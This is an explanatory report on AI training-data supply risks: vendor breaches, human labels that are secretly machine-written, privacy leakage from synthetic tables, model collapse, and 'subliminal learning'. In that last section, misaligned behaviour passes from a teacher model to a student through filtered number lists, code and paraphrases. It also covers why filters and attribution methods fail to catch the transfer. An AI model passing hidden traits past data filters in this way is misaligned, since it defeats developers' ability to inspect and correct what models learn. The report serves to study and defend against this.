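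The 4-terabyte figure is less well supported than its appearance in both news reports and court papers suggests. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) takes its breakdown from court filings and the hackers' claims, while a complaint described on the law firm Hausfeld's *Mercor Data Breach* page takes the same numbers from public reporting. Both may rely on the extortionists, who gain by making the theft sound large. However, the extortionists' samples give the claim some support. According to Nolan, they appeared to include Slack messages, internal support tickets and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems.

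Mercor's account and the complaint may conflict less than they seem to, because forty thousand people are 0.8 per cent of five million, which a company could reasonably call a very limited subset.

Meta paused its work with Mercor after the breach. A spokesperson confirmed this to the *Wall Street Journal*, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). OpenAI said it was investigating but had not stopped its projects, and Anthropic had made no public comment by early April, according to The Next Web. The laboratories were mainly worried about exposing their methods. Instructions to a data vendor show what a developer wants its next model to learn, how it selects examples and how it judges answers. A competitor could learn a good deal from these instructions without seeing any of the finished data.

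Integrity failed in the two software packages, and confidentiality failed at Mercor. It is an open question whether Mercor's training data was also altered. Its June announcement covers whose information the breach affected, but not whether the intruders could have edited the records that contractors were producing. Nobody has claimed that they did, and extortionists have little use for altered data. Customers who received data from Mercor around that time would still want to know, and whether they can demand an answer depends on their contracts.

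In October 2026 attackers compromised LiteLLM again by a different route. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that a key to one of the company's internal tools had gone into a public repository in May, and that the company removed the file but never cancelled the key. According to Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, an attacker used the key to obtain three access tokens and published another malicious version. Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. By late October no organisation had publicly confirmed a resulting breach.

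### Machine-written work sold as human work

Data can also be unreliable when no intruder has tampered with it. A developer pays for human writing because it wants what a model can't yet supply, such as a specialist's judgement or the way ordinary people phrase a question. But a worker paid by the task earns more by pasting in a chatbot's answer. The data is then not authentic, as in the invented case of the agronomists' dataset.

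Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) made the first well-known estimate of how often crowd workers use language models to do their tasks, in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*. They paid 44 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to summarise extracts from medical papers. They recorded keystrokes to see who had pasted text, and trained a classifier to recognise ChatGPT's summaries. They estimated that between 33 and 46 per cent of the workers had used a language model. The sample was small, and chatbots summarise quickly and well, so the estimate doesn't generalise to other kinds of work.

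A follow-up study, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2023), tested ways to discourage workers from using language models. About 30 per cent of workers used a model when nobody told them not to. Asking them not to and making it harder, for instance by disabling copy and paste, roughly halved that share. The machine-written summaries were good but resembled one another, while workers asked not to use a model left out more of the essential terms. A vendor that checks only the quality of each answer may therefore favour workers who use a model despite being asked not to.

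More recent evidence suggests the habit has persisted. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025), 34 per cent of people surveyed on a popular platform for recruiting research participants said they had used a language model to help answer open-ended questions. The true share may be higher, since some may not have admitted it. However, these people were answering researchers' surveys, not producing training data.

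The closest evidence from a vendor concerns Scale AI, one of the largest. In June 2025 the business magazine *Inc.* reported on internal documents about the company's work for Google in 2023 and 2024. In them, staff complained that contractors were submitting "spam", including chatbot-generated reasoning. Scale AI disputed the article and said it had safeguards to remove spam before delivery. The documents are evidence that contractors submitted such work, but they don't establish how much of it reached Google.

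None of these sources measures how much machine-written text laboratories buy labelled as human-written. Specialists earn more than Mechanical Turk workers and have reputations to protect, which should make them less tempted to paste in chatbot answers. But chatbots have become much better at specialist work since 2023, so a reviewer is less likely to spot a pasted answer by its mistakes.

Vendors can monitor their workers more closely, but doing so can expose confidential information. According to the lawsuits that PYMNTS describes, Mercor monitored contractors' computers and shared the results with clients, and the breach exposed screenshots of those computers. Screenshots can show whether an expert wrote an answer or copied it, but they can also capture whatever else is on the screen. The plaintiffs also allege that Mercor's practices included training clients' models on material that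 may belong to other companies. If so, data written by people can still come with a false account of who owns it. Mercor strongly disputes the lawsuits' claims.

### Many customers, few suppliers

The harm from each of these failures depends on how many developers use the same supplier. Mercor worked for several competing laboratories, and The Next Web points out that a single breach could expose the secrets of all of them. A change to a popular dataset on Hugging Face would reach everyone who downloaded it afterwards, and then every model built on their models, which would be hard to find.

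When laboratories share a data vendor, breaches are rarer but affect more laboratories at once. Suppose ten laboratories each use a different vendor, and each vendor independently has a 2 per cent chance of a breach in any year. The chance that at least one laboratory is affected is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent, and the chance that all ten are affected in the same year is almost zero. If all ten share one vendor with the same risk, a breach affects all of them, but the chance of one is only 2 per cent a year. The average number of laboratories affected is 0.2 a year in both cases.

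As a supplier grows, it becomes a more valuable target for thieves, but it can also afford better security. Hugging Face's automated monitoring detected the intrusion within days, whereas a small repository might never have noticed it. Hugging Face also reconstructed thousands of actions from its logs.

Using several vendors isn't a simple remedy either. If one laboratory sends its confidential instructions to all ten vendors in the example, its own chance of a leak rises from 2 to 18 per cent. Each vendor then supplies a smaller share of the laboratory's training data, but this gives limited protection against a backdoor, because the number of poisoned examples can matter more than their share of the data.

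Vendors' risks are also less independent than the example assumes, because vendors rely on the same software and services. The Next Web reports an estimate that LiteLLM is present in 36 per cent of cloud environments, so one malicious release could reach many data vendors at once. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes two breaches in October 2026 at Fireworks, which provides AI systems and tools to more than 10,000 customers. In the second, attackers got in through a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' development machines, and they took datasets, among other things. The workspace company Notion then had to tell some of its own customers, who may never have heard of Fireworks or its cloud provider, that the Fireworks breaches had affected them.

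Undeclared chatbot use can create a similar hidden dependence. A developer might buy the same kind of answers from two vendors and treat agreement between the datasets as a sign of quality. If contractors at both vendors had pasted the questions into the same chatbot, the datasets would agree even where the chatbot was wrong.

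## What does a synthetic-data service deliver, and what can go wrong by accident?

Contractors who paste in a chatbot's answers are supplying synthetic data under a false label. Other suppliers sell synthetic data openly, mainly in two forms. One is a table of artificial records that imitates a table its owner can't share, such as hospital admissions or card payments. The other is text, code or dialogue written to train a language model.

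### Imitating a private table

NVIDIA offers an early-access product of this kind called Safe Synthesizer. According to NVIDIA's *About Generating Safe Synthetic Data*, the customer uploads a table and chooses which kinds of personal information the software should find and replace. NVIDIA recommends doing this before training, to keep details such as names and addresses out of the training data. The customer also sets some real records aside. The software then fine-tunes a language model on the table to learn its patterns and correlations, as NVIDIA's *Data Synthesis* explains. The tuned model writes new rows, and the software scores them for quality and privacy. The customer then downloads the artificial table and an evaluation report.

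Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a synthetic-data service for organisations that want to train a model on their combined data. AWS added it to Clean Rooms in November 2025, for models that predict a number or a category (AWS, 2025). One participant writes a database query that selects the records and sets the privacy limits, as AWS's *Considerations for synthetic data generation* describes. The service then generates an artificial table, and the training code never has access to the real records.

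The owner of the source table can compare the synthetic table with it, but later recipients can't, because the synthetic table was made to keep the source private. Those recipients depend on the evaluation report and the privacy settings, if the owner passes them on.

### Writing text for a language model

NVIDIA also publishes Data Designer, open-source software for generating training text, and has used it to prepare training data for its Nemotron models. *NeMo Data Designer* (Greco, Mulepati and colleagues, 2026) describes several of the pipelines used for this, including one used to teach a model to turn plain-English requests into SQL, the standard language for querying databases.

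For each record, the software first drew conditions at random from lists, such as an industry, a difficulty level, a database product and a writing style. The designers chose the lists and the odds, so they could control the mix without relying on a model to vary its own output. Language models then wrote a request, an invented database for it to refer to, and a query to answer it. The invented databases included irrelevant columns and dates stored as text, as real ones often do. Programs checked whether each query was valid for its database product, and five language-model judges scored its quality. Of the 300,000 candidates, 96,500 were kept.

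Other pipelines start from seed data, which may be documents, program code or a few example questions. To teach a model to search the web, NVIDIA's team turned 50,000 paths through Wikidata, a public database of facts, into 24,000 riddles. An agent tried to solve the riddles by live web search, and about 7,000 of its attempts passed the checks. The team kept the full record of each attempt, including the search results. This kind of synthetic data therefore contains text from real websites and carries the risks of web data.

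Filtering can also change the mix of records. Suppose a pipeline writes equal numbers of easy and hard questions, and 45 per cent of the easy ones pass the checks but only 15 per cent of the hard ones do. Three-quarters of the finished set will be easy questions, although the design specified half. For this reason, Greco and colleagues advise designers to compare the accepted records with the intended mix.

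Whoever runs the pipeline can see all of this. Greco and colleagues recommend keeping the seed identifiers, the prompts, the names and versions of the models, the judges' instructions, the pass marks and the rejected records. Data Designer can upload a file describing the design along with the finished dataset, but a vendor can also deliver the records alone. The sample SQL record that Greco and colleagues print gives the database product, the difficulty, a validity flag and a relevance score, but doesn't name the model that wrote it.

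### Why developers want it

A generator can produce examples that a developer needs but that a web crawl may lack. For instance, companies often want a model to answer in JSON, a format that software uses to exchange data, with exactly the fields they specify. Few web pages pair such a specification with a correct answer. NVIDIA generated 9,949 verified examples, and training on them raised a small Nemotron model's accuracy on one test of this skill from 80.2 to 86.9 per cent. On another test, which also covered formats absent from the examples, accuracy rose from 64.5 to 72.1 per cent. NVIDIA reported these figures for its own tool and model, but there is little room for lenient scoring because a program can check whether an answer has the required fields.

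Generated text can also cover rare cases. If the seed documents contain too little physics, a designer can sample physics topics more often. An imitation table is less useful for this. If a hospital's table contains 12 patients with a rare disease, a generator can write 12,000 artificial ones, but all its information about the disease in that hospital still comes from the original 12.

The main advantage of a synthetic copy is that fewer people handle personal data. Engineers often can't look at private records, which makes it hard to find mistakes or have people label examples. Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to DP-fy Your Data* that a properly protected synthetic copy solves this, because staff can inspect, filter and label it like any other dataset. They also warn against the common belief that synthetic data is private merely because it is synthetic.

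### How artificial records reveal real people

An artificial table can reveal that someone was in the source data without copying their record. Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025) show this in *The DCR Delusion* with a dataset from the 1994 US census in which exactly one person had the Netherlands as their native country. When the team trained a generator on data that included this person, 92 per cent of the artificial tables contained at least one record with that country. When they left the person out, none did. Anyone who knew of the person could therefore tell from one such record that they were in the source data. That may not matter for a census, but it would for the patient list of an HIV clinic.

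Membership inference is an attempt to establish whether a particular record was in the training data. Many vendors and researchers use a simpler privacy check, which measures the distance from each artificial record to the most similar real one, then measures the same distance for real records that were not used to train the generator. The table passes if the artificial records are no closer than those unused real ones.

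The tables that revealed the Dutch-born person passed the distance check. The census data has 15 columns and the check gives them similar weight, so one revealing value hardly affects the distance. The artificial records with that value were not the ones most similar to the person's own record. NVIDIA's *Private by Design: Introducing NeMo Safe Synthesizer* describes its output as having no one-to-one mapping to the original records, and these tables would also fit that description.

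Yao and colleagues tested nine combinations of dataset and generator. In seven, every artificial table passed three common similarity checks, yet membership inference worked on many of the records. They measured its success by AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In one test of 1,000 census records, the attack scored at least 0.6 on 200 records and at least 0.8 on 54. The attacker had to know the person's record and train 1,000 generators on similar data. Few outsiders could do that, although a competitor with similar customers might.

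AWS has the better kind of check, described in *MLSyntheticDataParameters*. The customer sets a maximum score for membership inference, and generation fails if the artificial table exceeds it. Even so, a good score rules out only the attack that the service tried. *Ensembling Membership Inference Attacks Against Tabular Generative Models* (2025) compared attacks on nine generators and 57 datasets and found that no attack was consistently the best. Generators also differ in how well they resist attacks, and *Membership Inference over Diffusion-models-based Synthetic Tabular Data* (2025) reports that one of them, TabSyn, resisted all the attacks in the study.

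Synthetic text leaks less about the training data than the model that generated it does. In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) started with film reviews or news articles and added canaries, unique pieces of text whose traces a tester can look for later. They repeated each canary 12 times, fine-tuned a language model on the data, and used it to generate a synthetic set of the same size. An attacker with only the synthetic text could detect the canaries with an AUC of up to 0.74 for reviews and 0.68 for news. An attacker with access to the model scored above 0.9.

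The artificial text contained few long phrases from the canaries, so a search for copied sentences would have found almost nothing. The attack instead counted pairs of neighbouring words, which were slightly more common if a canary containing them had been in the training data. The 12 repetitions make this a severe test, and a review that appeared once would be harder to detect. A customer's complaint that appears in a dozen emails is closer to what Meeus and colleagues tested.

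### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change the output of a program. Let M be the program that produces the artificial table, and let D and D′ be two source tables that differ by one record. M satisfies the definition if, for every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Under differential privacy, adding or removing one person's record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. Designers usually set δ below one divided by the number of people in the table. The parameter ε (epsilon) limits what an attacker can learn. Ignoring δ, an attacker who starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a person is in the table can become at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε) confident of it after seeing the artificial data.

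| ε | Largest change in probability (e^ε) | Highest confidence an attacker can reach from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73% |
| 3 | 20 times | 95% |
| 10 | 22,026 times | 99.995% |

Ponomareva and colleagues describe the privacy guarantee as reasonable when ε is below 10 and strong when it is below 1. AWS requires customers to choose an ε between 0.0001 and 10, whereas NVIDIA's Safe Synthesizer makes differential privacy optional. AWS also says its synthetic tables irreversibly hide who was in the source data. When ε is 10, the mathematical guarantee of differential privacy alone doesn't support that claim.

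If the Netherlands never appears in tables made without the Dutch-born person's record, it can appear in tables made with that record with a probability of at most δ, whatever the value of ε. But if it appears by chance in 0.005 per cent of tables made without the record, an ε of 10 allows it to appear in every table made with the record. The guarantee describes the worst case, and actual leakage is often much lower, so Ponomareva and colleagues recommend also testing for leakage with attacks.

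To meet the definition, the training program limits how far any one record can move the model's weights and adds random noise to each adjustment. The owner can then generate as many records as they like from the finished model without weakening the guarantee. The guarantee covers only the data used in this training, so it doesn't protect anything the base model had already memorised.

A customer should also ask what counts as one record. If ε is 1 for each row and a patient has ten rows, one per visit, the bound for that patient is about 10. A guarantee that covers a person's entire contribution is stronger, but it requires more noise or more people.

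Noise added for privacy makes the data less useful mainly for small groups. Ponomareva and colleagues give the standard deviation of the noise needed to publish a count as √(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε when ε is below 1. For a table of 50,000 patients with a δ of 0.00001, that is about 10 patients when ε is 0.5 and about 48 when ε is 0.1. Either error is negligible in a count of 20,000 women, but an error of 48 could double a count of 40 patients with a rare disease or reduce it to zero. A real generator measures many quantities and has to divide its privacy budget among them, so the noise in each is larger.

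Ponomareva and colleagues mention an interview study in which economists, medical researchers and other data experts feared that such noise would lead to wrong conclusions. People who need a synthetic table to study rare cases have the most reason to worry about the noise, but patients with rare conditions also most need the protection it provides.

### Narrowing

A generator tends to write more of what is common and less of what is rare. If developers train new models on its output, and then train further models on the output of those models, the rare material can disappear. Researchers call this model collapse.

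Chance alone can remove a rare subject from the training data when each model learns from the previous model's output. Suppose 1 per cent of real texts about gardens mention hedgehogs. A developer collects 100 of these texts and trains a model that reproduces their frequencies exactly. The model writes 100 new texts, the developer trains the next model on those, and so on. The chance that the first batch of 100 contains no hedgehogs is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 per cent, and once a batch contains none, no later model can learn about them. The chance that hedgehogs have disappeared rises to 53 per cent by the second batch and to more than 80 per cent by the tenth.

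Lowering the generator's temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most likely choices, can speed this up. Halving it from the normal value squares the odds, so odds of 1 to 99 become 1 to 9,801. Hedgehogs would fall from 1 per cent of the texts to about 0.01 per cent in a single round.

Shumailov and colleagues made model collapse widely known with experiments published in *Nature* in 2024. As *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises their finding, indiscriminate training on model-written content caused irreversible defects. Rare events from the original data vanished, and the models' output became much less varied.

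Others, including Gerstgrasser and colleagues in the same year, replied that the outcome depends on what happens to the real data. Collapse is a danger when each round of synthetic data replaces the data before it, but developers can keep the real data and add to it. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, write the training mix in round *t* as

Dₜ = (1 − λ)D₀ + λpₜ,

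where D₀ is the real data, pₜ the current model's output and λ the synthetic share. Suppose each model mentions hedgehogs a fifth less often than its training data did. With synthetic data alone (λ = 1), their share falls from 1 per cent to 0.11 per cent after ten rounds. If half of every mix is real (λ = 0.5), it settles at about 0.83 per cent. The real data restores some hedgehogs in every round, so they become a little too rare but never vanish.

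Researchers disagree about how much synthetic data is safe. Xie and Hu's review concludes that collapse is inevitable without real data, and that even a small share of synthetic data can cause it. *Context Collapse* mentions a theoretical result that as little as 0.1 per cent synthetic data can stop a model from improving with more data, but also an assessment that many catastrophic scenarios assume unrealistic training. According to *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026), earlier studies found that stability depends on how good the first model is, how much real data remains and how the size of the training set changes.

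Researchers disagree about model collapse partly because they define "collapse" differently. Some mean that a model becomes useless. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) counts a model as collapsed if its error is significantly larger than it would have been with the same amount of natural data. By that definition, a developer who runs out of real text and adds synthetic text could end up with a collapsed model that is still better than the previous one.

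Buying one synthetic dataset and mixing it with real data is very different from the ten rounds in the hedgehog example. The K2 Team, for instance, trained working models on partly synthetic pretraining data. Greco and colleagues cite large experiments in which models reached a given level of accuracy with less training when rephrased web text was mixed with natural text, but not when it was used alone. The more likely harm from a single purchase is that answers become repetitive and unusual cases are missing. A buyer can check for this without access to the generator by comparing the dataset's number of distinct phrases and share of rare subjects with those in a sample of real text.

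### Inherited errors and biases

Errors in synthetic data can come from the seed or from the generator. A model that rewrites web text can copy an accidental error from its source, just as most of the claims that Graf and colleagues planted survived rewriting. The generator can also add new errors, such as the doubtful sentence about earthworms in the liming example.

Checks catch some kinds of error much better than others. The security company CrowdStrike used Data Designer to write plain-English descriptions of database queries that its analysts had written, then fine-tuned a model on the pairs. According to Greco and colleagues, 96 per cent of the queries the finished model wrote were valid, but they averaged only 2.50 out of 5 for meaning. A leading commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did slightly worse on both measures, so the task was hard and the synthetic descriptions may not have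 caused the low score. The result still shows that a validity check is a poor test of whether a query does what the user asked.

Pipelines therefore use language models to judge meaning, but a judge may share the generator's mistakes. Suppose 10 per cent of generated answers are wrong. An independent judge that rejects 80 per cent of the wrong answers and 10 per cent of the right ones leaves an error rate of 2.4 per cent. If the judge instead accepts half of the wrong answers because it shares the generator's mistakes, and rejects 80 per cent of the other half, the error rate is 6.9 per cent. Data Designer lets users assign the same underlying model to both jobs. NVIDIA's team used an independent judge for its questions about long documents.

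Bias is harder to filter out because it may be a sign that an imitation table is accurate. If a bank refused too many loans to one group in the past, a faithful copy of its records will contain the same refusals, and the copy will score higher for them on a quality report that measures resemblance. Ponomareva and colleagues suggest also comparing error rates between groups. The table's owner can do this before releasing it, but someone who buys the copy can do it only if the columns that identify the groups are still there.

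### An unnamed generator

A vendor doesn't have to say which model wrote its data, and the model may change from one delivery to the next. In Data Designer, each step of the pipeline refers to a model by a label, such as "writer" or "judge", and a separate setting maps each label to a model. The operator can switch models without changing the prompts or the rest of the design. Two batches from the same design can then come from different models, with different errors, and look alike to the customer.

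An operator who records the model's name may still not know exactly what ran, because if another company hosts the model, it can change the model without notice. Greco and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to regenerate such a dataset exactly, and recommend recording the version "where available". The generator's identity also matters because a model can pass on hidden traits to another that shares its base model.

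Hosting also raises a privacy question, because the prompts and pieces of seed data go to the company that runs the generator, which may store them. If a customer sends confidential documents to a synthetic-data vendor, the vendor may pass them to a company whose name the customer doesn't know. Greco and colleagues advise operators to record where each provider processes this material and how long it keeps it.

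The terms of use also depend on the generator. Some AI companies forbid customers to use a model's output to develop competing models, and open models have their own licences. The vendor agreed to those terms, but the buyer may never have seen them. If the vendor had no right to sell the output as training data, the buyer may find out only after training, when it can't simply delete the records from the model.

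## Can a model pass hidden behaviour to another through the data it generates?

A buyer who doesn't know which model wrote a synthetic dataset can't tell what unwanted behaviour that model may pass on through it. Developers often use distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher), to give the student a skill. They filter out any answers they don't want it to copy. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) showed that filtering may not be enough, because a student can acquire a teacher's preferences or harmful behaviour from data unrelated to either. *Nature* published the peer-reviewed version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, in April 2026.

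### Preferences hidden in numbers

The main experiment used GPT-4.1 nano, a small commercial model from OpenAI. The team turned it into a teacher with a system prompt, an instruction that a model receives before each request. The prompt told the model that it loved owls and thought about them all the time. The team then gave the teacher a few random numbers and asked it to continue the list, and repeated this thousands of times. A program discarded every answer that wasn't a plain list of numbers in the required format, so the remaining data contained no words. Finally, the team fine-tuned the original model, without the owl prompt, on the lists and asked it about its favourite animal.

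*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that the student named owls 48 percentage points more often than the baseline. Cloud and colleagues also trained a control student on number lists from the same model without the owl prompt, because fine-tuning on numbers might itself change what a model says about animals. Students preferred their teacher's favourite animal more strongly than either the control student or the original model did. The effect appeared for several animals and trees.

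A more worrying version of the experiment used a misaligned teacher, meaning one that gives harmful answers where its developers intended helpful ones. The teacher had been fine-tuned to write insecure code, which earlier research had found can make a model give harmful answers on many unrelated subjects. The teacher's number lists passed on the misaligned behaviour even after the team removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

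Developers rarely train on random numbers, so the team repeated the experiments with program code and with step-by-step solutions to maths problems. In one maths experiment, the misaligned teacher wrote the solutions, and the team kept only those with correct answers and harmless-looking reasoning. The student trained on them still became misaligned, while students of aligned teachers did not.

Cloud and colleagues then searched the data for traces of the traits. They read many examples, asked language models to classify the data, and put examples into a model's prompt to see whether the model could identify the trait. None of these methods reliably detected the traits.

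### The role of the starting model

Lists from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher did not pass the preference for owls to a student based on Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba, and transfer between different GPT models mostly failed too. This suggests the lists contained no subtle reference to owls, since other models should have been able to learn from one. Transfer did work between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, and Cloud and colleagues think this is because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint, a saved state of an earlier model. In the *Nature* version, they describe the condition for transfer as having the same base model or a "behaviourally matched" one.

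The team also proved a theorem that helps to explain this. It applies when a teacher and a student start with identical weights and a slight change to the teacher's weights gives it the trait. If the student is then trained to imitate the teacher's output, one sufficiently small training step moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, whatever the inputs.

The simplest case, in which training reduces the squared difference between the two outputs, shows why. Let *t* be the change that turned the starting model into the teacher, and let J record how strongly each weight affects the output on the chosen inputs. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about J*t*. To reduce that difference, a training step of size η changes the student's weights by *s* = ηJᵀJ*t*. Multiplying the two changes together gives

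*s* · *t* = η‖J*t*‖² ≥ 0.

A positive product means the student has moved in the teacher's direction. The product is zero only if the teacher's change did not affect the output on those inputs, so the student has nothing to learn from them.

Suppose a model has two weights, and its teacher version has the first raised by 1 and the second by 2. On some unrelated input, raising the first weight by 1 adds 3 to the output, and raising the second by 1 adds 1. The teacher's output is higher by 5, so the student closes the gap by raising both of its weights, the first more than the second. This moves it towards the teacher, though its weights don't match the teacher's exactly. In an unrelated model, the same output might rise when the first weight falls. That student would lower its first weight and move away from the teacher, even as its output came to match. The weights of unrelated models also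 don't correspond to each other, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

The theorem guarantees a direction but not a distance. It covers one small step, whereas fine-tuning takes hundreds of larger ones, and a student can move towards the teacher without moving far enough to show the trait. It also assumes that the teacher's weights have changed. In the owl experiment they had not, because the preference came from a prompt, so the theorem applies there only by analogy. (The effect also occurs when fine-tuning gives the teacher its preference.)

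Cloud and colleagues confirmed the basic idea in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. A student network that started with the same weights as its teacher learned to recognise digits, although its training included no pictures of digits and none of the teacher's scores for the ten digits.

### From numbers to ordinary prose

Developers who use a model to rewrite web text need to know whether the rewritten text can pass the model's traits to another model trained on it. Gisler and colleagues tested this using GPT-4.1 nano as both teacher and student. They gave the teacher a favourite animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on subjects unrelated to animals, such as how microscopes work. A second model discarded any paraphrase that it scored at 0.95 or lower for faithfulness, and a keyword filter removed mentions of the animal. The team then fine-tuned a student on 10,000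 of the remaining paraphrases and compared it with a student trained on a neutral teacher's paraphrases.

The student's preference rose by 19.1 percentage points for dolphins and 11.1 for eagles, but by only 2.6 for elephants and 2.1 for wolves. The result for owls had been striking with numbers, but here the increase was 3.6 points, which could have been chance.

The team also had the dolphin-loving teacher paraphrase insults to dolphins, for example that they are vicious bullies. Training on these faithful paraphrases still raised the student's preference for dolphins by 18.1 points, and the equivalent increase for eagles was 12.8 points. A reader checking the data for favouritism would have concluded that it was biased against the animals. Gisler and colleagues used models to judge faithfulness, with some manual checks, so slight differences in tone may remain. A second judge found softened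 insults in fewer than 0.5 per cent of samples, which seems too few to explain the results.

In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) later found the effect in other kinds of data: lists of names, colours and minerals, answers to common-sense questions, and summaries of news stories. Its strength varied widely. With news summaries, a preference for whales transferred almost completely, while a preference for giraffes did not transfer at all.

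### How the signal gets into the data

A language model represents its current text as long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can often change its behaviour by adding a fixed list, called a steering vector, to these activations. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that a prompt such as "You love cats" has much the same effect as adding a steering vector, and that a student model trained on the prompted model's output learns to add a similar one.

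To test this, they measured the average difference the prompt made to the teacher's activations. When they removed this vector while the teacher was writing its number lists, almost none of the preference passed to the student. When they added it to a model without the prompt, that model's lists did pass on the preference. They also found a matching vector in the trained student, and undoing that part of the change from training removed more than half of the acquired behaviour.

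On this account, a vector for cats makes a model more likely to talk about cats, but it also has meaningless side effects, such as making certain digits slightly more likely. A content filter removes mentions of cats but leaves the digits. A student with the same base model can reproduce those digits by learning the same vector, which also makes it more likely to talk about cats. In an unrelated model, the vector for cats has different side effects, so learning the digits doesn't make that model more likely to talk about cats.

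The account also predicts which traits will transfer. Across 16 animals, the ones that Blank and colleagues could steer a model to favour were generally the same ones for which the preference passed to a student. For four animals, steering never worked and the preference did not transfer.

Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, tested whether the link between a model's favourite animal and the numbers it generates depends on meaning. For example, a model that loves cats might write more nines because people say cats have nine lives. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy copy as both teacher and student. If meaningful associations carried the signal, noise should have weakened it, but the transfer became 1.9 times stronger in a Gemma model and 1.3 times stronger in a Llama model. This supports the idea that accidental connections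 matter, but they ran only one form of the test and don't claim that noise is the main cause in unaltered models.

The two teams disagree about what the student learns from a prompted teacher. Hadley and Gultepe found that students imitated a steering vector only if the teacher's preference had come from one. Differences in measurement may explain part of the disagreement. Hadley and Gultepe built their comparison vector from requests such as "Tell me about cats", whereas Blank and colleagues measured the effect of the prompt itself. But Hadley and Gultepe also tried to train a single vector directly on data from prompted teachers, and it did not reliably produce the preference. A single vector may therefore explain the effect in some models but not in others.

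### Traits that change on the way

The student may not end up with exactly its teacher's trait. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teachers a favourite colour, city or animal from sets of 30, and measured how training on their data changed the student's probability of giving each of the 30 answers. They tested 30 combinations of model, subject and type of data, using 900 teachers in total. In 678 cases (75.3 per cent), some other answer gained more than the teacher's favourite. In 508 of the 900 cases, an answer from the same group as the favourite, such as a similar shade, gained more than the favourite.

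The clearest example came from a teacher model whose favourite colour was vermilion. Its student was about 54,000 times as likely as a control student to answer "red" and about 500 times as likely to answer "scarlet", but only 1.2 times as likely to answer "vermilion". Because these are relative figures, the huge increase for "red" also means that the control student almost never gave that answer. The probabilities of all the reddish answers rose together early in training, and those of "red" and "scarlet" later rose more than the others.

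A tester who checked the student only for the teacher's preference could miss that the student had acquired a related one. A harmful equivalent would be a teacher biased towards one company and a student that favours a related company, although Zhao and Zhong tested only harmless preferences.

### Conditions under which the effect disappears

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect is too fragile to be a dependable route for hidden behaviour. Most experiments on open models have used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by training only a small addition to the original weights, which stay fixed. A setting called the rank limits how complex that addition can be. They found that transfer was weak at very low and very high ranks and strongest in between, peaking at rank 8 for a preference for cats and rank 64 for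 a preference for eagles. It disappeared with full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer under full fine-tuning in any of the three models they tried.

The transfer of behaviour also depends on the prompt. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen model on lists from a teacher model that favoured wolves, using Qwen's standard system prompt. When they tested it with the same prompt, it named wolves 50.4 per cent of the time, up from 8.9 per cent before training. With no system prompt, the figure was 12.9 per cent.

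The effect's fragility makes accidental transfer less likely, but it's a poor safeguard. Cloud and colleagues got their most consistent results through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service works. Many other commercial fine-tuning services use LoRA. A company that fine-tunes a model with its standard system prompt will usually run it with the same prompt, so the training and test conditions that favour transfer also occur in normal use. If the company tests the model under a different prompt, it could miss the trait, which could then appear after deployment.

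Findings also differ on which models are susceptible. Nief and colleagues saw no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1, but Hadley and Gultepe's student models, also based on Llama 3.1, named the teacher's preferred animal almost every time. This makes it hard to predict from published results whether a particular pairing of teacher and student is safe.

### Attempts to find the trait

Data attribution estimates how much each training item contributed to a behaviour. It doesn't depend on the items' apparent meaning, so it might find data that a reader can't. In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tried three attribution methods on three open models, with three animals for each model. They ranked the number data by its estimated contribution, then trained one student on the top tenth and another on the bottom tenth. They scored each method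 by the difference between these students, where 0 meant no difference and 1 meant a difference as large as the whole effect of the training.

The best method scored between 0.25 and 1.30 when it ranked individual tokens. When it ranked whole records, its score was indistinguishable from zero in three of the nine combinations of model and animal. The other two methods had no significant effect in more than a third of the settings. Even within one model, separation was good for dogs and poor for elephants, and the team found no consistent explanation. A developer using such a ranking to clean a dataset couldn't tell beforehand whether it would work.

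A stronger method compares teachers with different preferences. The teachers would usually write the same next token. The tokens where they differ are called divergence tokens, and leaving them out of training removes much of the effect. Weckbecker and colleagues found that this was the most effective way to rank individual tokens in most cases. However, it requires alternative versions of the teacher, which a buyer of finished data won't have.

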